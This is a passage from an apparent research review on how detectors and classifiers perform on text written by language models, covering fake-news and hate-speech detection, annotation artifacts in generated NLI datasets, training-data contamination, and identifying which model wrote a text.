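Eight of the ten detectors caught a larger share of ChatGPT's fake articles than of human-written ones, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the other two caught a smaller share. On average, the detectors accepted real articles from both sources equally often, which they would not have done if they had treated ChatGPT's style as a sign of fakery. So classifiers trained on human writing generally did better here on generated text, though the advantage was modest. ChatGPT paraphrased to produce its real articles and invented stories for its fakes, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

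The detectors trained on GossipCop also did better on ChatGPT's political articles than on those written by people. They caught 68% of ChatGPT's fakes, compared with 51% of people's, and accepted 82% of its real articles, compared with 67% of people's. The evidence is weaker here, since there were only 97 fakes from each source. The real articles written by people were also about ten times as long as the human-written fakes, which may have caused errors in detectors trained on celebrity news.

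The study also shows how quickly a detector can switch to judging authorship. When ChatGPT had written a third of the fakes in the training data but none of the real articles, the detector based on RoBERTa-large caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes, but its accuracy on real articles written by ChatGPT fell from 80% to 22%. It had come close to being a pure detector of ChatGPT's style, which would have rejected virtually all of those real articles.

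Transfer from generated text to human-written text was much worse. Detectors trained entirely on ChatGPT's articles, both real and fake, caught at least 95% of its fakes, but none caught more than 47% of human-written fakes. On NLI, Naive Bayes scored 82% when trained on SNLI and tested on GPT-4's items, but 51% when trained on GPT-4's items and tested on SNLI. In both tasks, classifiers trained on human-written text, which was more varied, recognised many of the cues in generated text.

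### Hate-speech detectors

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing hate speech detectors on text that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. Three prompts asked for negative text and three asked for positive or neutral text. The models were run both with and without jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, of which human labellers judged 3,641 hateful and 4,197 not hateful. Because generated text appeared under both labels, a detector could not succeed by flagging everything a model had written.

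The human-written comparison texts came from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table shows the average F1 score of the eight detectors for each source. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Shen and colleagues averaged it over the two labels.

| Writer | Average F1 of eight detectors |
|---|---|
| People | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| OPT | 0.70 |
| Dolly2 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 |
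| Baichuan2 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna | 0.87 |

In 46 of the 48 combinations of detector and generator, the detector scored higher on the generated text than on human-written text. The six open-source detectors were trained on tweets and other online comments. The training data of the other two, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, is not public. Moderation may have had an advantage on some of the generated texts, since OpenAI designed it for text sent to or written by its own models.

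The gap is hard to interpret because the two kinds of text differ in more than authorship. The human-written texts come from a separate dataset with its own labels. Prompts that ask directly for negative or positive statements may also produce fewer borderline cases than social media does. The advantage on generated text also did not hold for every topic. Perspective scored 0.83 on generated texts about straight people and 0.76 on human-written ones, but for texts about gay people it scored 0.67 on generated texts and 0.80 on human-written ones. The overall ranking of the detectors was still similar on both kinds of text, with a rank correlation of about 0.83.

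GPT-4's texts were much harder for the detectors to classify than GPT-3.5's. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.88 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.62 on GPT-4's, and Moderation's fell from 0.91 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's more varied vocabulary and partly to its swearing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, often for enthusiastic emphasis, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts dropped from 82% to 46%. In terms of the formula above, profanity had become a more common but less reliable cue for the detectors.

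The paper concludes that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models. That may be true, but the main evidence is a comparison of two models from one company, and text from OPT, an older Meta model, was also harder to detect than most. The result shows that how closely a model's text resembles human writing depends on the task. GPT-4's NLI items were the easiest of the three generated sets for classifiers trained on human text, while its texts in this study were the hardest of six to detect.

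### WANLI and models that see the premise

WANLI is the clearest counterexample. It is a dataset of 107,885 NLI items that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers checked, and models trained on human-written data do badly on it. Liu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of MultiNLI's items on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. They grouped each with four similar items that had the same label.
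2. They showed each group to GPT-3 and asked for new items of the same kind, including new premises.
3. They kept the half of the new items on which RoBERTa-large's predictions had varied most between stages of its training.
4. Two crowd workers labelled each remaining item and could revise or discard it. In the end, workers had revised only 3.5% of the items in the dataset.

RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI and given both sentences, scored 90.3% on MultiNLI and 64.6% on WANLI. The lower score is weak evidence that GPT-3's writing is difficult in general, because the third step in building WANLI selected items that had confused this same model. Some items also have no clear answer. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 items on which the workers had disagreed, and agreed with each other on only 49% of them.

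In the reverse test, RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI scored 75.4% on WANLI and 80.2% on MultiNLI. A model trained mostly on generated text thus did better on human-written items, the opposite of the GPT-4 result. Accuracy can rise on a new source simply because the new test is easier, whoever wrote it.

WANLI also has weaker artifacts than MultiNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI when the two datasets were the same size. Apart from "not" and "no", the words that predicted labels in WANLI, such as "second" and "was", were mostly different from those in MultiNLI, so a classifier trained on MultiNLI would find few of the cues it had learned. It probably helped that people labeled the items after GPT-3 had written them, unlike in Proebsting and Poliak's sets, and often chose labels other than the intended ones. Only 15% of the items were labeled as contradictions,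 although the examples shown to GPT-3 were balanced across labels.

However, generating the premises introduced new clues to the label. A classifier that saw only WANLI's premises scored 42.9%. In MultiNLI, the premise alone can't help predict the label because each premise appears once with every label.

Other ways of generating items may preserve more of the human cues. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (2024), Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues tuned a very large language model on MultiNLI and had it write both the hypothesis and the label. Its output had nearly the same balance of labels as MultiNLI, with 31% contradictions. A smaller model they trained on the same task often copied part of the premise for an entailment and made a simple change, such as adding a negation, for a contradiction. Crowd workers use the same shortcuts, so classifiers trained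 on MultiNLI would probably have an advantage on a test set with such items.

Proebsting and Poliak never gave their classifiers the premise, so none of this shows how much an ordinary NLI model trained on SNLI would gain on GPT-4's items. Earlier results from Gururangan and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The model they tested was 20.7 points more accurate on "easy" SNLI items, which a hypothesis-only classifier could solve, than on "hard" ones. BERT's hypothesis-only accuracy was 16 points higher on GPT-4's items, so 16 more items in every hundred would be easy. If the model were as accurate on GPT-4's easy and hard items as it was on SNLI's, its overall accuracy would rise by about 3 points (16 × 0.207). The true figure could be quite different, since GPT-4's items may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the cues. Current language models have even less to gain, since those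 that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested made few errors.

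## Testing why human and model writers leave the same cues

Classifiers trained on SNLI do well on GPT-4's items because GPT-4 and the crowd workers left many of the same cues. One possible reason is that both received the same instructions, including the same example about two dogs. Another is that some ways of writing a true, possible or false sentence are easier than others for any writer. GPT-4 may also have been trained on SNLI, or on datasets like it, and reproduced their style.

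Someone building a test set would address the cues differently depending on their cause. Instructions are easy to rewrite, but if the task itself encourages shortcuts, the builder has to change the task or filter the results. If the generator learned to write this way in training, the builder may need a different generator.

The three causes can operate together, but they predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

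| Change | If the instructions cause the cues | If easy strategies cause them | If training on SNLI causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different example in the prompt | Cues change for people and models | Cues mostly stay | The model's cues mostly stay |
| Replace photo captions with other kinds of sentence | Words from the example still appear | Cues change with the subject matter | Some caption cues, such as "sleeping", persist |
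| Remove SNLI and its copies from the training data | No change | No change | The model's cues resemble the workers' less |

### How examples influence human writers

The best evidence on the effect of instructions comes from crowd workers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) obtained the instructions for 14 language benchmarks, most of them question-answering tests. For each benchmark, they read the examples shown to the workers, picked out the most common word pattern, and counted how often it occurred in the finished dataset. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the items the workers wrote. One set of instructions, for questions about how long events last, had three examples, all starting with "how long did". About 88% of the resulting test questions used "how long".

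That alone does not show that the examples caused the pattern, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. So Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in the field to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions. In the duration task, 38% of questions used "how long" without examples and 68% did with them. In the other task, working out who or what a text refers to, the share of questions using "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%.

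The survey is tiny, but it suggests that two of the proposed causes are real. The 38% is roughly what the task produces alone, and the examples add the other 30 points. The split between the two causes was different in the second task, where few people would have chosen the pattern unprompted.

None of the 14 benchmarks that Parmar and colleagues studied is an NLI dataset, and the patterns they examined are mostly ways of starting a question, which need not reveal the answer. SNLI's instructions are riskier because they attach each sample sentence to a label, so a worker who imitates the sample for "definitely false" also creates a cue to contradiction. Adding more examples to the instructions may not prevent this. In five of the 14 benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the instructions, and those five had relatively many examples.

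The give-away words in the generated versions of SNLI suggest that language models also reuse words from their prompts. But the prompt explains only some of the cues that GPT-4 shares with the workers. "Outdoors" is in the prompt's example about the dogs, but "sleeping" and "interacting" are not.

### How the task limits the choices

Most of SNLI's photo captions describe an activity. As *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* points out, it is therefore unsurprising that contradictions mention an activity that can't happen at the same time, such as sleeping or swimming. Writers of entailments have a limited choice of general words for people doing things together. "Interacting" is true of almost any two people in a photo, so several writers could choose it independently.

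This account fits the observation that the writers were more alike in the kind of sentence they wrote than in their exact words. The crowd workers' contradictions were most often about sleeping and GPT-4's were most often about swimming, but both serve the same purpose. If GPT-4 had only learned SNLI's word frequencies, sleeping should have been its most common topic too.

Most of WANLI's cues differed from MultiNLI's, even though GPT-3 was prompted with MultiNLI pairs. This may be because GPT-3 did not have to fit a sentence to a given premise. Another possible explanation is that the pairs contained fewer cues to copy, since the researchers had chosen ones that confused a classifier.

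An SNLI-trained BERT did much better on GPT-4's items than on Llama's or Mistral's. All three models received the same prompt and captions, so neither the instructions nor the task can explain the gap by itself. GPT-4 may have followed the instructions more competently, with fewer wrong labels and fewer odd habits such as Llama's use of celebrities, or it may have had more exposure to SNLI.

### Whether the generators had seen SNLI

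Copies of SNLI are certainly in the kind of data that language models train on. For the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit evidence that test data had leaked into training data, and collected 566 entries. The entries include SNLI development or test items in the large public text collections C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama v2.

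The evidence about GPT-4 is indirect. The report lists 16 evaluation sets with some contamination in GPT-4. They include GLUE, a bundle of language tasks that contains MultiNLI, without specifying which part of GLUE was affected. SNLI isn't listed, but its absence means little because the list depends on what the contributors happened to test, and outsiders can't search GPT-4's training data. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately included training items from two mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, but this doesn't establish that it used SNLI.

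Researchers can also look for signs of memorisation by asking a model to complete test items. *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes such a check on an NLI dataset about clinical trials. GPT-4 was given half of each statement and asked to complete it. It scored 0.033 for exact matches and 0.322 for partial ones, which suggests that it had not memorised the test set.

The same check would be harder to interpret on SNLI because its hypotheses are short and formulaic. A model that completes "The man is" with "sleeping" might have memorized the item or guessed well. To tell which, researchers would need new hypotheses that people had written for new captions. If GPT-4 reproduced the endings of SNLI's hypotheses much more often than those of the new ones, that would be good evidence that it had memorized some of SNLI.

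Llama-2's likely exposure to SNLI is easier to trace. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta began fine-tuning the chat version on a public collection of instructions and answers, which *The Flan Collection* (2023) identifies as the Flan 2022 Collection. The first version of Flan, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), included both SNLI and MultiNLI. Another public collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), also contains tasks made from them, but those were reserved for evaluation. Llama-2 was therefore probably trained on SNLI. Meta found that much of the available third-party data lacked diversity and quality, and it is unclear how much the early data influenced the final model.

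Even if Llama-2 did train on SNLI in this way, it may have learned mainly to label hypotheses. In instruction data, the premise and hypothesis are usually in the question, and the label is the answer. A model learns to write hypotheses only if the hypothesis is the answer in some tasks, or if its pretraining data includes the raw dataset.

Of the generators, Llama has the best-documented route by which SNLI could have entered its training data, yet a classifier trained on SNLI did much worse on Llama's items than on GPT-4's. This is weak evidence against training exposure as the main cause of the shared cues. It would be stronger evidence if GPT-4 were known to have had little exposure to SNLI.

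Finding SNLI text in training data also doesn't show that a model was trained on the hypotheses. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and marked test items that shared a run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with the training text. Under their loosest criteria, they marked large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI. They suspect this is because the premises came from public sources, such as the photo captions used in SNLI.

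They then compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the unmarked items and found almost no difference. This suggests that the overlap did not raise scores, but only the larger model's result is informative, because the smaller model never scored above chance on either dataset. The comparison also measures only how well a model labels items, so a model could have picked up the workers' way of writing without scoring higher.

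### Why a check for copying can miss a learned style

Proebsting and Poliak checked for copying by measuring how many words each generated hypothesis shared with the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, treats each sentence as a set of words and divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two sentences combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

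Identical sets of words score 1 and sets with no words in common score 0. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the worker's entailment was "There are two women outdoors" and GPT-4's was "People are outdoors". They share two words, "are" and "outdoors", out of six different words, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The contradictions, "There are two women in the living room" and "Two women are swimming in a pool", share four of eleven words and score slightly higher, at 0.36, although one is clearly not a copy of the other.

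The average word overlap was 0.19 for Llama, 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Mistral. For hypotheses of eight or nine words, that is about three shared words, some of which will be words like "a" and "is". This is strong evidence against large-scale verbatim copying. But the study doesn't report the overlap between two people writing the same kind of hypothesis for the same caption, so it doesn't show whether 0.20 is more or less than independent writers would produce.

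Reviewers of the paper objected that a model might paraphrase SNLI instead of copying it, which Jaccard similarity would miss. For example, "A pair of ladies is outside" means much the same as the worker's entailment above but shares no words with it, so it would score 0. Proebsting and Poliak responded by reading thousands of examples and concluded that the generated hypotheses differed in content from SNLI's. They describe this review in a short footnote, without counts or criteria, but large-scale paraphrasing would have been hard to overlook.

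However, a model can learn a style without repeating any particular sentence. A model trained on thousands of SNLI contradictions in which someone is asleep might write "The man is sleeping at home" for a new caption about a cyclist. If the worker had written "The bike is broken" for that caption, the model's sentence would pass both checks, because the overlap would be small and the content different, but it would still contain a cue learned from SNLI.

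The overlap scores measure something other than shared cues. Mistral's hypotheses overlapped most with the matching SNLI sentences, but a BERT model trained on SNLI did worse on them than on the other two models' hypotheses.

Proebsting and Poliak planned a more direct check with the three models whose training data is public (OLMo-7B-Instruct, Dolly v2 and GPT-J), but had to drop it because those models wrote inaccurate entailments. A model that can't follow the instructions is a poor substitute for GPT-4, because any difference in its cues might come from its errors rather than its training data.

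Better open models now exist. The two OLMo 3 models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested labelled at least 94% of their new NLI items correctly, so they might also be able to write usable items. Searching the training data is still difficult. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) used the earlier OLMo 2 and notes that testing for contamination was harder than expected, since most methods need an enormous index of the training text.

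### Shortcuts and memorisation in models that answer

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did have access to such an index. In a November 2026 study, they examined why models still do well on NLI tests after researchers delete many of the words. The models may remember the items from training, or the remaining words may contain enough cues.

The experiment tested eight language models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, two sizes of OLMo 3, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o and Grok 4.7. It measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained after a class of words was deleted.

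The smaller OLMo 3 model, for instance, scored 88.3% on MultiNLI and 70.9% after the researchers deleted every noun. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy (37.6 of 55 points). Damaged sentences push some models towards a single answer, and Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MultiNLI items without nouns. The accuracies reported here include a correction for this. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers subtracted its average preference for each answer from that answer's score, then chose the answer with the highest result.

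The models other than Grok 4.7 kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which people wrote to fool NLI models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Its results come from only 400 items per task.

If memory explained the difference, there should be more signs of exposure to MultiNLI than to ANLI. The researchers used three indicators:

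- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen3.8-27B had to fill in a missing word that appeared nowhere else in the item. It succeeded on 29% of MultiNLI items and on 27% to 34% in the three parts of ANLI.
- **Probability of rare words.** A model that has seen a text tends to assign higher probabilities even to its least predictable words. On this measure the larger OLMo 3 model seemed more familiar with two parts of ANLI than with MultiNLI. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
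- **Exact matches.** The researchers searched OLMo 2's training text for sequences of 13 words from each item. They found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI items and of more than 70% in two parts of ANLI, which take their premises from Wikipedia. They rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset, with 18 matches among 448 in MultiNLI.

So deletion did more damage on the dataset with more signs of exposure. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found against all other items, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of deletion. Only seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. But the matches come from OLMo 2's data, not that of the OLMo 3 models they tested, and an exact search misses reworded copies. The researchers also found too few hypotheses to test whether exposure to them made a difference.

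The 368 new items get around much of this uncertainty, because none of the eight models could have seen them. Besides the 168 MultiNLI-style items and 148 cue-free ones that GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote, they include 52 pairs of sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the percentage of above-chance accuracy that each model kept on the two generated sets:

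| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
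| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, though some of the gaps are small. This is weaker evidence than eight independent results, because every model answered the same items. Most items were labeled by a single volunteer out of 14. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the two sets differ in more than their cues.

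Memorization of the items can't explain these results, but it is harder to show that the models were using shortcuts. Suppose the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" and the hypothesis is "The women are not hiking". Without nouns, these become "Two are hiking in the" and "The are not hiking", and a model can still reasonably detect the contradiction by comparing them. If only nouns and verbs remain, the hypothesis becomes "women are hiking", which agrees with the premise, so a model that understood both sentences perfectly would get this item wrong. Deleting "not" removes a cue to the label, but it also changes what the hypothesis means.

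Another test by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis partly addresses this. They used a simple hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MultiNLI, to divide the new MultiNLI-style items into those it labelled correctly and those it did not. Deleting the nouns lowered the models' scores by 11 to 28 points less on the correctly labelled items than on the others, and the difference was statistically clear for seven of the eight models. The results on MultiNLI itself were mixed. Both OLMo 3 models and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier had labelled correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorisation of MultiNLI for the models whose training data is secret.

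These findings concern how models answer NLI items, and they do not explain why GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote the items as they did, since neither was tested. The new items provide some evidence on this. Their premises are from September 2026 or later, so the generators could not have copied existing hypotheses for them. Even so, the classifier trained on MultiNLI did better on the items written in MultiNLI's style than on MultiNLI itself. A model can therefore leave the same cues as human writers without copying whole items.

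The classifier was much less accurate on the cue-free set, so the generators could largely avoid these habits when told to, but this does not show where the habits came from. The prompt for the MultiNLI-style items included that dataset's instructions and some of its training pairs, so the generators could have picked up the habits from the prompt, from earlier training or from the task.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

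The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's training set would exclude SNLI and everything derived from it. Both copies would then write hypotheses for the same new captions. If a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did clearly worse on the hypotheses from the copy that had never seen SNLI, training exposure would be at least part of the cause. If the classifier did equally well on both sets, the shared cues would have to come from the prompt, the task or general habits of English.

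Removing SNLI would be laborious because its sentences also appear in versions with added explanations, in instruction collections, and in research papers that quote them. MultiNLI would also need to be removed, since its writers followed a similar procedure. The original photo captions could stay because they contain none of the workers' hypotheses.

A cheaper version would fine-tune two copies of an open model, one on SNLI and one on an altered SNLI with different cues, where people in contradictions might, for example, be juggling instead of sleeping. If the second copy began to write about juggling when given new captions and an ordinary prompt, that would show that a model can carry a dataset's cues into its own writing. It would not show that this happened with GPT-4, which only someone with access to OpenAI's training data could check.

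Testing the instructions requires no training. Researchers could give the same generator the original example about the dogs, an example on another subject, or no example, and ask new crowd workers to write under the same three conditions. They could repeat this with premises that don't describe activities, such as sentences from contracts, to see which cues depend on photo captions. With 3,000 items per condition, the classifier's accuracy would vary by chance by about one percentage point, so researchers could detect even a modest effect of the example.

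## Tracing text to the model that wrote it

GPT-4 and crowd workers share many wording habits, but each model used to rebuild SNLI also had its own recurring phrases. Such phrases can identify the model that wrote a test without revealing the correct answers.

### Signatures and annotation artifacts

A pattern is a signature if P(writer | pattern) differs from P(writer), and an annotation artifact if P(label | pattern) differs from P(label). Suppose that two models each write 100 entailments, 100 neutral hypotheses and 100 contradictions, and leave these patterns (the numbers are invented):

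| Pattern | Model A | Model B | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly apostrophes | 60 hypotheses under each label | None | The writer |
| "sleeping" | 40 contradictions | 40 contradictions | The label |
| "may" | 50 neutral hypotheses | None | Both |

A curly apostrophe identifies model A with certainty, but it is equally common under all three labels, so it doesn't help a hypothesis-only classifier predict the label. The word "sleeping" appears only in contradictions, but either model could have written it.

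Researchers use authorship classification to look for signatures. They give several models the same prompts, train a classifier to predict which model wrote each response, and measure its accuracy on new responses. If all the models wrote the same way, the classifier could not do better than chance.

### Naming the model behind a chat reply

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 replies to the same chat prompts from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 replies per model to train a classifier built on LLM2vec, a language model adapted to represent whole texts as lists of numbers. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of the remaining replies, compared with 20% expected by chance.

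The signature did not depend much on the subject. A classifier that distinguished four smaller open models scored 96.3% on replies to prompts similar to those in its training data, and 88% to 99% when the prompts came from a different collection. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, where chance is 25%.

To find out which features carried the signal, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version. These are the results for the five chat models:

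| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full reply | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone was nearly enough to identify the model. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helped, but it would not help with most test items, which are plain sentences. When the researchers told the four smaller models to write plain text, accuracy was still 91.4%.

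Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries. Accuracy stayed above 90% after paraphrase and translation, so Sun and colleagues concluded that meaning matters more than exact wording. The models differed in content, with GPT-4o giving more detail and Claude keeping to the main points. But a paraphrase can also preserve the order of the points and the space given to each, so the classifier may not have relied on meaning alone.

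### Signatures after rewriting

In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, however, Armstrong (2026) found that paraphrasing greatly reduced a classifier's accuracy. He trained the classifier on texts about financial risk by seven models, and it identified the right model 98.7% of the time, where chance is about 14%. After other models had rewritten the texts, accuracy fell to 53.1% on paraphrases and 29.0% on versions in the style of company filings. Translating the texts into another language and back lowered it only to 96.7%.

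Armstrong's result probably differs from Sun and colleagues' because their classifier learned from paraphrased text, while Armstrong's learned only from the originals. When Armstrong added examples of all four kinds of rewriting to the training data, a similar classifier scored at least 99.3% on them. So paraphrasing changed the signatures without erasing them. A classifier's failure on a paraphrased test set is therefore weak evidence that the text can't be traced to the model that wrote it.

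Generated text can also keep traces of the model after people edit it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited generated text to match their own style, but the results still resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the editors' own unassisted writing. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster when the researchers mapped them by similarity.

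### Current models and their relatives

The newest models can recognise one another's writing without any special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They showed each text to five models and asked who wrote it, without offering a list of candidates. The table shows how often the best three named the right company or the exact model:

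| Model doing the naming | Company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |

Some of the clues they cited are just punctuation habits that differ between models. GPT models use curly quotation marks, Gemini mixes curly and straight ones, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes.

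The models scored low at naming the exact model partly because of what they had seen in training. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead.

Signatures also change between versions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, applied Sun and colleagues' method to short texts from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained the classifier on an early version of each family. It identified the right family for 99.6% of new texts from those versions, but only 72.0% of texts from later ones. Their own method, which compares how well a separate language model for each family predicts the text, identified the right family for 84.3% of texts from later versions. Some of a family's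 style therefore persists, but a classifier needs updating as new versions appear.

A model can also pick up another model's signature by training on its output. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on replies by Llama and the other on replies by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. GPT-4 could have picked up habits from SNLI in a similar way.

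Raw training text can have the same effect. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to tell several large web collections apart. The classifier could often also tell from a model's writing which collection the model had trained on.

This kind of inheritance may explain some of the mistakes in Desai and colleagues' study. The three best models named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, and K3's texts shared some of Claude's habits, such as dry wit. But for most other open models they mistook for Claude, their explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, so they may simply have named a company they knew.

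### Evidence that models write alike

Other studies emphasise how similar different models' responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses per model to each. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river. The researchers converted the responses into lists of numbers and compared these by cosine similarity, where 1 is the most similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

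These figures are less striking against a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs answering the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains even against this baseline.

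Neither study compares the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People might often compare time to a river too, since the metaphor is very old.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When he asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories with published records of people's answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. This is the clearest evidence that models share habits that people don't, although choosing a word from a category is much simpler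 than writing a test item.

Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, trained detectors to separate CNN news articles from continuations written by one small language model. Most of the detectors detected other models' articles about as well as those of the model they were trained on, which suggests that the models have features in common. But they did badly on genuine BBC articles. They may have learned to recognise CNN's style and treat everything else as generated, in which case their success with other models is weaker evidence of common features.

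### How models can be alike and still recognisable

A similarity score averages over everything in a text, while a classifier can focus on the few features that differ, and small differences add up over many choices. Suppose two models face the same kind of choice 100 times in a text, such as whether to write "people" or something more specific. Model A writes "people" 90% of the time and model B 80%, and each choice is independent of the others. The models agree on any one choice 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a reader who sees only that choice can identify the writer with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A reader who counts all 100 choices can reach about 92%.

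Counting the choices would separate a person who writes "people" half the time from either model almost perfectly, because the models' shared preference is much larger than the difference between them. Ko and colleagues found this pattern in real text. On later versions of the five families, the classifier's accuracy in naming the family dropped to 72%, but the same method still separated generated from human-written text almost perfectly.

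The studies of similarity also contain signs of individual style. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's responses resembled only its own other responses, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote a response. In Parikh's census, models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the second most common. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Yet models from the same family shared some rare answers more often than he would expect from how often they give unusual answers in general.

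### Traceable test items and scores

These authorship studies used chat replies and longer texts, not benchmark items. A single NLI hypothesis would probably be harder to trace. In Sun and colleagues' study, accuracy kept rising with the length of the text until about 256 tokens, while a typical SNLI hypothesis has fewer than ten. The first token of a chat reply was enough for about 50% accuracy, but probably in large part because of openings such as "Certainly", which a test item would not have. A whole test set should be easier to trace than a single item, since thousands of short items offer far more evidence.

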